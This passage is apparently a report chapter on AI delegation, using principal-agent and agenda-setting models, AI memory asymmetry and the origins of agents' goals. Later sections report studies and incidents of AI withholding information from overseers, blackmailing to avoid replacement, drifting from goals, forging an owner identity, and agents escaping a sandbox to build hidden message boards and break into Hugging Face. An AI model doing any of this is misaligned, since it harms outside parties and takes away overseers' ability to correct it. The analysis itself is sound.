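The cost of inquiry may also rise relative to everything else. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that as automated work becomes abundant, human verification is the scarce and valuable step. If the cost in the worked case were 8E² instead of 2E², the principal with α = 0.5 would find out in about 3 per cent of cases, almost as rarely as the one whose trust in her system was 0.9. An outsider who counted approvals could hardly tell whether a principal trusted her system or found inquiry too costly.

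In the human version, though, an overloaded principal gets more initiative from her staff, because the agent chooses e and works less hard if he expects her to overrule him. Aghion and Tirole show that a firm does best to give her more subordinates than she can comfortably supervise, since her overload makes a promise not to interfere believable. An AI system that analyses every case regardless of how often people overrule it needs no such promise. With e fixed at 1, anything that makes inquiry harder only costs the principal money, so the usual argument for a hands-off boss is much weaker.

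It may still apply to the people around the system. *From Automation to Augmentation* (2026), a framework for designing workplaces that use AI, cites research on principals who want effort from their human staff. Such a principal may avoid delegating to an AI system even when it is more accurate, because delegation gives the staff less reason to invest in their own judgement. She would also need that judgement to check the system. If her staff stop developing it, her cost of inquiry rises and E falls again.

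### If the principal is wrong about α

All of this assumes that the principal knows α. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) argues that this assumption is unrealistic for AI systems and examines when someone who is unsure of a system's alignment should delegate to it.

In the worked case, a moderate error does little harm. A principal who believes that α is 0.9 when it is 0.5 sets E at 0.025 instead of 0.125, and loses 0.02. If α is actually 0.1, she ends up with about 0.12, slightly less than she would have had without an AI system. The serious danger comes from options that are worse than doing nothing, which the model excludes by requiring α to be positive. If the system's preferred option would harm her as much as her own best option would benefit her, so that α is −1, the same trusting principal can expect to lose 0.95. Aghion and Tirole mention a very negative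 α in a footnote, as one reason a principal might never hand over formal authority.

She could correct her estimate if she could observe α, but α is harder to observe in an office than in the model. In the model she knows what her best project is worth, so she would learn from one disappointing result that the agent's favourite isn't hers. A housing board can see that the roofs it paid for don't leak, but not what the tenants would have gained from new kitchens. It finds out what it passed up only when it investigates for itself, which at E = 0.025 is five decisions in two hundred. A high estimate of α, right or wrong, therefore keeps the board from seeing most of the evidence that could correct it.

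One remedy is to check more than the individual decisions seem to justify. In the worked case, a principal who believes α is 0.9 and raises E from 0.025 to 0.1 gives up only about 0.011 and gets four times as many chances to discover that she is wrong. Another remedy follows from a different footnote in Aghion and Tirole. If some projects would do real harm, a principal who knows nothing can still refuse to approve anything until the agent has ruled out the harmful ones, but this works only if the agent can supply evidence that she can verify.

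*Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (Dixon, 2026) proposes adjusting an AI system's authority as evidence comes in. The organisation acts on a weighted average of the system's recommendation and a second one from an independently validated process. The system's weight depends mainly on its record and the risks involved, rather than on the confidence it reports. In simulations against five simpler policies, this one did best when the AI was fragile, improving or good. When the AI was persistently poor, a simpler rule that pulled decisions back towards the second recommendation did better. Both approaches need a second recommendation. The housing association had one while its old manager still kept her spreadsheets, but by year five nobody could have produced one.

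### The power to propose

The principal can lose control of a decision even if she knows everything about it. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, studied votes in which one party makes the proposal and the others can only accept or reject it. Their typical proposer is a school superintendent who sincerely believes in spending more on schools.

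Suppose a proposer wants to spend 120 and needs the approval of a voter who wants to spend 50. If she votes no, spending falls to zero. She judges any amount by its distance from 50, so 100 is exactly as bad for her as nothing. He proposes 100. Romer and Rosenthal assume that an indifferent voter votes yes, though in practice he could propose 99 to be safe. The proposal of 100 passes and leaves her no better off than if she had voted no. She knew what she was voting on and could veto it, but she was never able to vote for 50.

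The outcome depends heavily on what happens if the proposal is rejected. If spending would fall to 30 instead of zero, she would accept 70 at most. If it would stay at 50, nothing higher could pass. Romer and Rosenthal give the example of a highway department that wants to replace a bridge. The worse the old bridge is, the more the department can get voters to spend on a new one, although in standard cost-benefit analysis the best size for a new bridge would not depend on the state of the old one. They also discuss a plan in the US Congress to review every federal programme from a base of zero. Because a majority would never let many of those programmes lapse, they concluded that a default of zero could strengthen the agencies the plan was meant to discipline.

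They also suggested testing the model on Oregon's school districts. Each district could raise a sum without a vote, based on its 1916 spending plus 6 per cent a year. Many had spent little or nothing in 1916, so sixty years later their voters still faced a very low default. If the model is right, those districts should have spent more than otherwise similar ones.

If the housing association's board rejects the yearly repair plan, no contractor is booked for October. Nobody chose this default, and almost any plan is better, even one far from what the board wanted. The board could strengthen its position considerably with a standing rule that last year's plan continues until it approves a new one. In Romer and Rosenthal's model, the law fixes the default and the proposer can't change it. But in an organisation that stops employing planners, the default gets worse every year, so a wider range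 of proposals will pass.

*Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) shows that letting the planner try again after a vote can strengthen the planner, even though the board could hold out for a better offer. Suppose three representatives, for blocks A, B and C, would by default receive £30,000 each, and the planner's goal is to build up a central reserve. It first proposes £31,000 each for A and B and nothing for C, which leaves £28,000 for the reserve, and A and B outvote C. It then proposes £32,000 for A, nothing for B and £1,000 for C, which makes A and C better off, so they vote yes. Finally, it proposes nothing for A, £1,000 for B and £2,000 for C. B and C vote yes, and the reserve holds £87,000 of the £90,000.

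These representatives look only one vote ahead. Ali and colleagues prove that the proposer gets its favourite outcome even when voters foresee the later votes. Their result holds for any initial default, under a condition on preferences that is met when people are dividing money. A single approver is safer, because she can refuse everything and keep the default. So a board may be a weaker check on the proposer than one manager.

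The power to propose has limits too. In *The Setter Model*, Rosenthal (2012) wrote that the model he developed with Romer "puts enormous, restrictive structure on the political process". It assumes a single proposer, a single vote, and a proposer who knows what every voter would accept. An AI planner may meet the last condition more easily than a superintendent if it has years of approved and rejected plans to learn from. The single-proposer condition is the easiest to break, because a board that commissions even a rough rival plan from someone else can vote for something close to 50. Asking the same system for three options does less, because the system still chooses them.

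### When a system gains by withholding information

In the models so far, the agent gets its way without withholding information. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) considers when an AI system might have a reason to withhold it. The paper compares a system's reward function, the score that its designers train it to raise, to a contract. Neither covers every contingency. For example, a system that OpenAI rewarded for scoring points in a boat-racing game learned to circle the targets without finishing the race. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield regard such gaps as routine and largely unavoidable, which in Aghion and Tirole's terms means that α will usually be below 1.

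In "Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment" (2018), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield argue that whenever an AI system's reward differs from what people want, the person and the system are in effect playing a game, each pursuing their own goal. They apply Aghion and Tirole's model to systems that could also resist a change to their reward or evade a shutdown. They called this part speculative because nobody knew whether such systems would develop.

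Earlier models of human control had an AI system predict interventions from people's past behavior. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that what people know should also matter. As Wiener had warned, an off-switch is little use to an overseer who doesn't know when to press it, so a strategic system benefits from keeping the overseer ignorant. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield interpret the off-switch game, a model of a robot that can disable its own off-switch, as also describing whether the robot would share the information a person needs to use the switch. They add that if a system predicts that people may rewrite its reward, it can protect its current reward by withholding information that would prompt them to change it.

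Aghion and Tirole calculated when a human subordinate gains by helping his boss to investigate. Let β be the share of his best outcome that the subordinate gets from the boss's favourite project. If she finds out the payoffs, she chooses that project and he gets β. If she doesn't, he gets his own favourite, but only if he knows the payoffs himself, which has probability e. So he gains from helping her only if β is greater than e. A subordinate who knows little therefore has good reason to help. An AI system that always knows the payoffs has e = 1, so it never gains, because β can't exceed 1.

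In the worked case, suppose α and β are both 0.5 and the system could give her a file that halves her cost of inquiry. With the file, she would raise E from 0.125 to 0.25, and her payoff would rise from 0.53 to 0.56. The system's payoff, out of a maximum of 1, would fall from 0.94 to 0.88. A system that only maximises its score would therefore withhold the file, whatever the file contains.

Giving the agent formal authority removes this reason for silence, because a better-informed principal can then only advise. Aghion and Tirole find that an agent whose interests differ sharply from the principal's tells her more when she can't overrule him, although they doubt that the result would hold in a richer model. A principal who gave up her veto over an AI system that already knows everything would get little in return, because the system would gain nothing from her advice and so have no reason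 to tell her anything.

Real systems may not act on the incentive that the calculation identifies. Designers can train a system to disclose what it knows even when that lowers its score, and its behaviour then depends on how well the training worked. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that a system's willingness to ask for human input might reveal its alignment. A well-aligned system loses little when people substitute their own choice, so it has less reason to avoid asking. They also note that a badly aligned system could exploit this by asking often about matters on which it already agrees with people and acting alone on the rest. An overseer would have to look at which questions the system asks as well as how many.

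### What the vendor has already settled

Aghion and Tirole treat α as given, though they note that an employer can raise it through recruitment, training and rules about what staff may do. When a company rents a commercial AI system, the vendor does most of that training through alignment, which adjusts a model towards values such as safety and honesty before any customer uses it. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, tested how far customers can move a system's recommendations afterwards.

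Park, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements writing in his own name, defines the behavioural feasible set as the range of recommendations a system can realistically produce after alignment. Formally, it contains every pattern of answers within a certain distance of the system's baseline, which is the pattern it produces when the user asks a question neutrally. Customers can shift the answers within the set by using instructions and documents, but only someone with access to the model can enlarge it.

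Park measures the distance by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. If a system recommends option B in 90 per cent of neutral trials, bringing it to even odds takes a shift of 0.51 units. At 99 per cent it takes 1.61 units, and at 99.9 per cent it takes 2.76. Nobody outside the vendor can observe how large a shift the system allows, so he infers it from behaviour.

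Park's first experiment used twenty business dilemmas. In one, tests at a food plant show contamination below the legal limit but rising, and the company can either keep producing and monitor the levels (option A) or stop and find the source (option B). In every dilemma, alignment training would favour option B. Park presented each dilemma neutrally and then with three kinds of pressure towards option A: duty to shareholders, a threat of bankruptcy, and competition from rivals. He collected fifty answers for each version from each of four models. Two were small commercial models, OpenAI's gpt-5-mini and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. The others were Meta's Llama 3.1 8B before and after instruction and alignment training, which shows the effect of that training.

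Llama favoured option B in ten of the twenty dilemmas before training and in nineteen after it. Both commercial models chose B in every neutral trial. Park found that pressure turned a majority for B into a majority for A in 20 of 30 cases for the untrained Llama, 5 of 57 for the trained Llama, 15 of 60 for the OpenAI model and 1 of 60 for Claude. Neither commercial model reversed on physical safety or honesty. They differed most in cases where the harm would fall on outsiders; the OpenAI model reversed in 78 per cent of these and Claude in 11 per cent.

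In the second experiment, the two versions of Llama ranked shareholders, employees, customers, communities and sustainability in eight decisions, such as how to cut costs. The untrained version put shareholders first in 69 per cent of its answers, and the trained version in 28 per cent. The share for customers rose from 8 per cent to 42 per cent. Training changed which groups ranked highest, but the model weighted the groups almost as unequally as before.

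Park concludes that where a model never reverses, better prompting cannot help because the system is structurally unable to give certain recommendations. This conclusion goes further than his evidence. Each kind of pressure was a short passage in a deliberately simple prompt, so a detailed brief with the company's own safety data might have moved models that a sentence about bankruptcy did not. The untrained Llama's flexibility is also less impressive than it looks, because in the dilemmas where it favoured B, it did so only 58 per cent of the time on average, and a small push of any kind could have turned that into a majority for A. The experiment does provide good evidence that training shifted the starting point and that vendors differ.

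Rigidity is also sometimes useful. If a manager invokes bankruptcy to keep a contaminated line running, many customers, and perhaps his own board, would want a system to resist him. But then the people who trained the system for the vendor have settled the matter instead of the board, and they have never heard of the plant. The board won't vote on an option that the system never recommends unless a person proposes it. Because an update can change a system's leanings without notice, Park advises customers to repeat such tests with every new version. He also advises them to treat the choice of vendor as a policy decision.

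Park conjectures that managers who disagree about safety and speed, or about customers and staff, may find it a relief to let an AI system decide, because its fixed leanings replace an argument with a technical result. They would then delegate the decisions those leanings affect most, and might gradually lose the ability to settle such disputes themselves. Park has not tested this. A company could start testing it by listing the decisions it has passed to an AI system and checking how many its managers used to argue about.

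## What does holding the memory add?

Such a list is easy enough to make while the managers who had the arguments still work at the company. Five years later, most of them will probably have left, and their successors may have to ask the AI system what the arguments were about.

Aghion and Tirole's model leaves out memory, because it covers a single decision that looks new to both parties. In a real organisation, this year's decision depends on last year's, so a party that has kept the history has an advantage over one that has lost it.

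### Where the memory lies

An AI system can hold information from the past in four places. Training leaves traces in the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. During a session, the model also uses the text it can see, such as the user's request and any documents. The system may keep notes and databases outside the model, and the surrounding software usually logs what the system does. Control over these places is typically divided as follows.

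| Place | Who writes it | Who can read it | Who can edit or delete it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The developer, through training | Nobody, item by item; people see only the answers | The developer, by further training; removing a single fact is hard |
| Text in view | The user, the operator and the system's tools | The system, and usually the operator and user | The operator's software, which may shorten it; it lapses after the session |
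| Stored notes and databases | The system, background processes and people with access | The system, and people as far as the operator allows | The operator, often the system, and users within limits |
| Activity logs | The operator's or vendor's software | The operator or vendor, and the system if it has access | The operator or vendor, seldom the user |

The weights usually matter least for an institution's own history, because vendors don't normally train a model on one customer's files. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* says the company may use chats from personal accounts to improve its models unless the user switches this off. It does not train on business accounts by default.

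Stored notes are harder to keep track of. A ChatGPT user can read a summary of what it has stored about her, correct it and delete it, but the summary leaves out some details. A saved memory may survive after she deletes the chat it came from, so to get rid of a fact she has to delete the saved memory, the original chat and any file or connected app that contains it. Even then, OpenAI may keep a log of the deleted memory for up to 30 days. She also writes little of the memory herself. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes a process that synthesises memories for hundreds of millions of users over several years.

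Companies that build their own agents can get much more control. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes memories as ordinary files that developers can export, edit and roll back. A log records which agent and session each memory came from, and developers can give agents read-only access to a company-wide store. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) adds a scheduled process, also called dreaming, that reviews past sessions and reorganises the memory. Developers can inspect its changes first or accept them automatically. A busy developer will presumably accept them automatically, for the same reason that Aghion and Tirole's principal approves most proposals.

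*Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, a survey, describes how stored notes affect an agent over time. In slightly simplified form, *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) gives two equations:

action = π(input, R(M, input), goal)

new M = U(M, input, action, result)

Here M is the memory, R retrieves from it, U updates it, and π is the model's way of choosing an action. The agent's actions affect what it stores, which then affects what it does next. The operator may be fully entitled to edit M, but R and U run thousands of times between human inspections.

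### Memory power asymmetry

In *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human–AI Relationships*, Dorri and Zwick (2025) coined the term "memory power asymmetry" for a structural imbalance of power that arises when one party is far better able to record, retain, retrieve and integrate the history that both share. That party can then use and interpret the history selectively in ways the other cannot. Dorri and Zwick write mainly about firms and their customers, but in principle the imbalance can favour either side. It exists even if nobody exploits it.

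Holding the memory differs from ordinary information asymmetry because both parties were there. The seller of a used car may know about a fault that the buyer has never seen. A tenant who phoned her landlord about damp three years ago once knew everything that was said, but only the landlord can produce the transcript. Dorri and Zwick add that the imbalance grows as the system logs more conversations. This could be called a special case of information asymmetry, since a tenant who has forgotten the call lacks information that the landlord has. The distinction is still useful because the tenant needs only a copy of the transcript, while the car seller would have to reveal something new.

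Dorri and Zwick describe the advantage along four dimensions. Persistence is how long and how stably the records last, and accuracy is how well they match what happened. Accessibility is how easily someone can find the relevant record, and integration is how well records from different times, topics and channels are linked. A basement full of paper files may do well on persistence and accuracy. AI systems mostly improve accessibility and integration, since few people would read nine hundred repair files to find a pattern.

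They then propose four ways in which better memory becomes power:

- Strategic memory deployment means choosing which past episodes to bring up. In their example, an AI financial adviser reminds a user that he regretted his impulsive purchases last January, which may help him but also steers him.
- Narrative control means supplying the accepted version of what happened. In a dispute, the firm can cite its logs and dismiss the customer's recollection, as the canal engineer's superiors did in Asimov's story.
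- Dependence asymmetry arises when people leave the remembering to the system and can no longer manage without it, while the system works perfectly well without their memories.
- Vulnerability accumulation is the gradual build-up of a record of someone's fears, temptations and money troubles. For a housing board, the equivalent might be a record of which objections its members drop as soon as a proposal mentions cost.

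Dorri and Zwick's paper is conceptual, and they test neither its claims nor the six design principles they propose. They present the claims as propositions for other researchers to test, such as a prediction that people's well-being first rises and then falls as the asymmetry grows. They suggest comparing an assistant that keeps conversations for 30 days with one that keeps them for two years.

### Dependence when the staff keep changing

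Dorri and Zwick take the underlying idea from Richard Emerson, an American sociologist who argued in 1962 that A's power over B equals B's dependence on A. B's dependence rises with how much B wants something A controls, and falls as B gains other ways to get it. For example, the owner of the only well in a village has power over her neighbours until someone else digs another one.

Dorri and Zwick's customer depends on his assistant for access to their shared past. If he switches to another assistant, he has to explain himself again, but he can because he was present throughout. This is harder for an institution because the people who were present leave.

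Suppose a quarter of the housing association's staff leave each year and everyone is equally likely to go. Of those present at a decision, 75 per cent remain after one year, 56 per cent after two and about 24 per cent (0.75⁵) after five. Often only a few people really knew the reasons. If three did, the chance that all of them have left is about 44 per cent after five years and 84 per cent after ten.

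The 24 per cent may be too low for decisions made by long-serving staff, since newcomers tend to leave sooner. But it may overstate how much is remembered, because it counts the people who stay without allowing for what they forget.

Staff also left before there was any software, but the reasons for old decisions survived in minutes, letters and the stories that experienced staff told new staff. These were alternatives in Emerson's sense. Once staff can ask an AI agent, they have less reason to tell the stories or to file the letters where a person could find them. The association then depends more on the agent, even if the agent's memory never improves, because the other sources are disappearing.

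### When the system looks up the reasons

Suppose the minutes from year one show that the board chose the thirty-year horizon by five votes to four, mainly to satisfy a lender, and agreed to reconsider after three years. The minutes are in the repair planner's store with some forty thousand other documents. In year six, a new board member asks the planner why roofs always come before kitchens.

The planner searches the store and replies that the board adopted a thirty-year horizon in year one to keep long-run costs down. The answer is accurate and of reasonable length, but it leaves out the close vote, the lender and the overdue review. The planner would probably have found the passage in seconds if she had asked whether the board ever meant to reconsider the horizon, but she doesn't ask because nobody has told her there was anything to reconsider.

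In Aghion and Tirole's model, the principal's investigation succeeds or fails independently of the agent's. Here, the board member's investigation depends on the agent's search. If the search misses a document, she misses it too, but believes she has checked. A second question helps only if she happens to guess what is missing. She could read the minutes herself, but she would first need a reason to suspect that the search had missed something in them.

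Any short answer leaves things out, and so does any search that returns only the ten most relevant of forty thousand documents. ChatGPT can list sources beneath an answer that draws on its memory, but OpenAI warns that the list may not include everything that influenced the answer.

### How well current agents remember

Real agents often lack the excellent memory of the planner in this example. Wu, Ji and colleagues (2026) tested in *LongMemEval-V2* whether stored records could turn an agent into an "experienced colleague". They wrote 451 questions about specific websites, including an online shop's administration pages and a workplace request system, with answers scattered through records of up to 500 earlier tasks.

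Without the records, the best model answered 14.1 per cent of the questions correctly. This score is low partly because the researchers had removed questions that strong models could answer unaided. With the records, the strongest conventional retrieval system reached 48.5 per cent. The best system reached 72.5 per cent by keeping the raw records as files and having a coding agent search them.

Wu and colleagues also gave a coding agent exactly the records that contained the answers. It got about 90 per cent right overall, but only 52 per cent on "gotchas", the recurring local problems, such as the blocked culvert, that catch out newcomers. These were the questions it answered worst, and experienced staff are valuable largely because they know about such problems.

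On OpenAI's own tests, ChatGPT's factual recall rose from 67.9 per cent in 2025 to 82.8 per cent in 2026, and its long-term accuracy from 52.2 to 75.1 per cent, according to Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*. Specialised memory software doesn't always beat giving the model the whole chat history. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) reports that its own system, the best of the memory systems it compared, scored 65.6 per cent on an older test of long chat histories, while the same model scored 66.6 per cent with the whole history in view.

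Agents often get the answer wrong even though they can find the right record. In *MemTrace*, Long, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined thirteen memory set-ups and found that, when the set-ups failed, the evidence was retrievable ten times as often as it was missing. In a pilot for *When Does Memory Help?* (2026), agents that had the correct fact in view failed to act on it in 45 to 53 per cent of cases. So a manager who confirms that a policy is in the memory store can't assume that the agent follows it.

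### Notes that get worse with rewriting

Many agents soon replace their raw records with short lessons, which they keep revising as new work comes in. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, tested this practice on ARC-AGI puzzles, in which the solver has to work out the rule behind a few coloured grids. They gave GPT-5.4 the correct solutions to nineteen puzzles it could solve without any memory and had it write lessons from them. After ten rounds of revising the lessons puzzle by puzzle, it solved only 53 per cent of the same puzzles. When it instead wrote the lessons in one pass over the whole set, it still solved them all.

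The test on 19 puzzles may exaggerate the fall in accuracy, because it used only puzzles the model had already solved, and some of those successes could have been lucky. A repeat on 33 puzzles is probably a fairer measure. Average accuracy over ten runs fell from 58.5 per cent without memory to 38.5 per cent after ten rounds of revision.

In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues let agents inspect, revise and delete their own notes as they saw fit over 400 steps.

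| Model | Accuracy without memory | Best accuracy with memory | Accuracy after 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

All four improved at first and then declined, though Claude Sonnet 5 still ended above its starting point. One cause, according to Zhang and colleagues, is that rewriting a lesson drops the conditions under which it holds. In an office, rewriting could shorten "roofs before kitchens until the review in year three" to "roofs before kitchens".

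Rewriting can also make a memory store lose information as fast as an organisation does. If each monthly rewrite lost 2.4 per cent of the reasons in the store, about 24 per cent would survive after five years, the same as the share of staff remaining. The actual loss may be worse. *What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026) predicts that errors grow more than proportionally with the number of irreversible summaries, because a stored mistake affects what the system retrieves for the next one. If the system keeps the raw copies, it can recover details that a summary dropped.

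*More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) compared two kinds of memory, raw records and stored lessons, using three models on household, shopping and science tasks. Agents with raw records did better in seven of the nine combinations of model and task, and averaged 53.5 per cent against 49.0 for agents with stored lessons. A third design averaged 59.9 per cent. It keeps the raw records, writes new guidance for each task when that seems useful, and then discards the guidance.

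### Erasing, copying and correcting

These failures, and the operator's powers over an agent's memory, are evidence against the picture of an AI system that remembers everything while people forget. An operator can copy an agent's memory store, delete one day's memories from it, or give it to the agent's replacement, none of which an employer can do with a clerk's memory. According to Anthropic's technical reference *Memory Stores*, once someone deletes a store, nobody can retrieve its memories or their earlier versions. On this view, an AI agent is roughly a custodian of an organisation's memory, not its owner.

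Copying is the most useful of these powers because it creates an alternative. If the housing association can export its store and load it into a competitor's planner, it depends far less on the current one. It would still need some AI system to read the files. The largest histories in Wu and colleagues' test run to about 115 million tokens, the word fragments that models process. At three words to every four tokens and 250 words a minute, a person would need nearly three working years to read one.

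Deleting the planner's memory is a weak threat, because the association would mainly harm itself by erasing the only record of why it does things. The planner could carry on with whatever instructions and data remain, but the staff would lose the record of the culvert.

Correction works only if somebody notices the error and finds everywhere it has spread. Suppose the planner stores a faulty rule that damp always calls for replastering. It orders replastering for a year and later draws new lessons from the records of those jobs. Wang and colleagues point out that deleting the original rule changes neither the records nor the lessons drawn from them. They call this error reproduction. Their evidence is a set of associations between earlier and later lessons, which shows that the mechanism is plausible but not how often it operates. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) proposes linking every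 lesson to the run it came from so that an agent can check it, but acknowledges that the link does not show that the lesson is right.

The housing association could test how much it depends on the planner's memory in an afternoon, by picking ten decisions from year one and asking staff to explain them without using the planner. If staff can explain seven, the memory is a convenience, but if they can explain only one, the right to delete the store is of little use to them.

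### Power of the past

Scholars of collective memory disagree about who gains when machines do the remembering. Hoskins (2024), in *AI and memory*, describes a new battleground between humans and computers, in which people are losing control over what they remember and forget. Öhman (2025), in *Wherever there is AI there is memory*, disagrees that the conflict is between humans and computers. He argues that because the data that train an AI system are traces of what people once did, the past acts on the present through the system. He sees a danger that earlier generations will dominate later ones, and gives the legal system's growing reliance on machines as an example.

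Öhman is writing about training data, but his argument fits the housing association's store rather well. The preference for roofs came from nine volunteers, or five of them, rather than from the planner, and it still binds a board that has never met them.

But those volunteers also wanted the board to reconsider after three years, and that part of their decision has had no effect.

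## Whose goals does an AI system pursue when its users did not set them?

The members who now vote on the repair planner's proposals never chose its goal, and many users of AI systems are in the same position. The goal may come from whoever configured the system, from a principal who has since died, left or forgotten it, or from the system's training and the long tasks it works on. The goal's origin determines who, if anyone, could change it.

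### Whoever configures the system

In *The Authority Resolution Framework*, Shariff (2026) borrows a distinction from the sociologist Max Weber that is much like the one between formal and real authority. Shariff argues that AI agents make power more of a problem even though they have no interest in gaining authority for its own sake, because an agent without ambition is "a perfect instrument" for whoever controls its design.

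He uses "design" to mean the agent's objective, the actions it may take, and the data it consults to check whether it has authority to act. He wants organisations to record who controls each of these. At the housing association, nine volunteers wrote the objective, and somebody, perhaps the vendor's installer, entered the planner's £5,000 spending limit. Raising that limit to £50,000 would take a large share of the decisions away from the board without changing its voting rights. Most of the planner's data are records it wrote itself.

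Shariff observes that control over such settings is often spread across engineering, purchasing and vendor defaults, and that an organisation's list of who may decide what doesn't cover these. He recommends oversight from outside the technology department, for example by an external auditor, and admits this would limit the kind of job he hopes to hold. He hasn't yet tested his methods for measuring who really holds authority.

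His argument works best when one party knowingly controls the settings, as a vendor would if it tuned the planner to favour its own contractors. It is weaker for a default that nobody remembers choosing, because an instrument needs someone to use it. It also depends on the agent keeping to its permitted actions.

### Principals who die, leave or forget

*Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026) considers an extreme case of the absent principal. The paper is speculative design, which invents objects from a possible future to examine present choices, and most of what it describes has not happened. It concerns AI agents that run on a blockchain, a ledger that thousands of independent computers keep in identical copies so that no single party can alter or stop it. Such agents can hold money and pay for their own computing. A few already exist. Spore.fun, a project launched in 2024,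 runs agents that have their own wallets, raise funds and produce successor agents.

If the owner dies or loses the keys, or the organisation that owned the agent dissolves, the agent keeps trading. Hu and Fangting call such agents "feralized", by analogy with domestic animals that establish themselves in the wild. Without an owner to notice and correct behaviour she didn't want, markets and model updates keep changing the agent until its behaviour reflects whatever keeps it solvent. An agent that runs out of money stops, but anyone can revive it decades later by adding money to its wallet.

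Hu and Fangting's remedy is a fictional technical standard, dated 20 February 2035, that requires every agent to have a human owner and a named heir. Once a registry records the owner's death, the heir has a limited time to claim the agent. If the heir doesn't claim it in time, verified humans vote on a new owner. If too few vote, the agent passes into common ownership.

They then look for ways to exploit their own standard, working through the attacks in dialogue with language models. Thieves could bribe witnesses to declare a living owner dead. Automatic transfer at death would also give people a motive to kill the owners of valuable agents. Extra witnesses and waiting periods make theft harder, but each one brings back an institution that blockchains were supposed to make unnecessary. In the last attack, an agent assembles a fake human owner from purchased credentials, names its own wallet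 as heir, and inherits itself, all without the registry showing anything wrong. The Machine in *Person of Interest* similarly invented a human identity, Ernest Thornhill.

Few organisations run agents that nobody can switch off, and the repair planner would stop soon after the board stopped paying the vendor. But a subscription that renews automatically can keep software running after the person who wanted it has gone, even without a blockchain. Hu and Fangting describe an agent that drifts away from what its owner wanted. In this case, the planner is likely to have the opposite fault of sticking too closely to what nine absent volunteers wrote down.

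A successor would help in either case only if she learned the reasons for the goals as well as the password. The association could make one post-holder responsible for each standing goal and ask her to write down every year why the association still wants it. If she can't, the board should discuss the goal.

### Goals that change in training or during long tasks

An agent's goal can also change while whoever set it is alive and paying attention. Researchers call it goal drift when an agent departs over time from the goal in its instructions. Arike and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, gave agents a goal and then either exposed them to competing goals or had them temporarily pursue a different goal as a means to the first. They compared the agents' later behaviour with a neutral baseline over more than 100,000 tokens (roughly 75,000 words). All the agents tended to drift more when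 a long task required them to adapt and put them under pressure, but some kept to their goal much better than others.

The second design resembles what happens in offices when a means becomes an end. Suppose the board tells the repair planner to hold back spending over the winter to pay for four roofs in the spring. If the planner is still holding back in June, it is treating saving as a goal in itself.

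*Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) tested newer models in a stock-trading simulation, where each agent had to maximise the profits of a fictional hedge fund. The agents kept to this goal under pressure. However, when they started with the record of a weaker agent that had already drifted from the goal, they often continued its drift instead of correcting course. A model's tendency to put its operator's instructions above other text poorly predicted how well it resisted this drift.

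Much the same thing happens when an organisation replaces an agent and gives the new one the old one's notes. If the housing association moved the planner's memory store to a competing vendor, it would depend less on its current one, but it might also pass on a goal that had drifted and that nobody chose. The staff would have to check the notes for such goals as well as for factual errors.

Drift also has a benefit. *Inherited Goal Drift* points out that deceptive agents currently pose less risk because agents cannot keep to a goal over long tasks. Developers who fix drift also make it easier for a system to keep pursuing a goal that people have forgotten or would reject.

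Other experiments put a model's goal in conflict with its operator's. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, summarise the best-known set, by Lynch and colleagues (2025). In simulated companies, models learned that the company was about to replace them or had changed its aims. In one scenario, a model that handled the company's email learned that an executive planned to replace it and found evidence that he was having an affair. Lynch and colleagues reported that Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model, tried to blackmail him in 96 per cent of runs. Rauba and colleagues interpret the results as showing that a company can avoid such behaviour only if the model faces neither a conflict of goals nor a threat.

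The settings were contrived. The researchers put both the affair and the deadline in the model's inbox and left it few milder options, so a model trained on a great deal of fiction may have been continuing an obvious plot. However, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 55 per cent of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those in which it wrote that it was in a test, which counts against this explanation. The researchers didn't assign those beliefs at random, so the two groups of runs may have differed in other ways. In any case, the scenario was built to produce a conflict, so employers can't use these rates to estimate how often one will arise.

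### Two intrusions in 2026

Two incidents in 2026 affected real organisations, and in both OpenAI learned late what its agents had done. In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, in conditions that should have isolated them. Agents escaped and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release.

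OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that on 12 May, during training, an agent left a note for other agents in a place that OpenAI had not meant for messages, and this grew into a message board. In late May, one internal team saw activity on the board and some forbidden internet access. The leaders who handled a security incident on 5 July did not know that the board existed. Their repairs happened to wipe it, but after the tests resumed, an agent had set up another by 8 July.

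The break-in at Hugging Face began on about 11 July, and Hugging Face announced it on the 16th. OpenAI's own monitoring raised an alert on the 19th, and its staff connected the alert to the break-in on the 20th. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), they made the connection when they asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that it already had.

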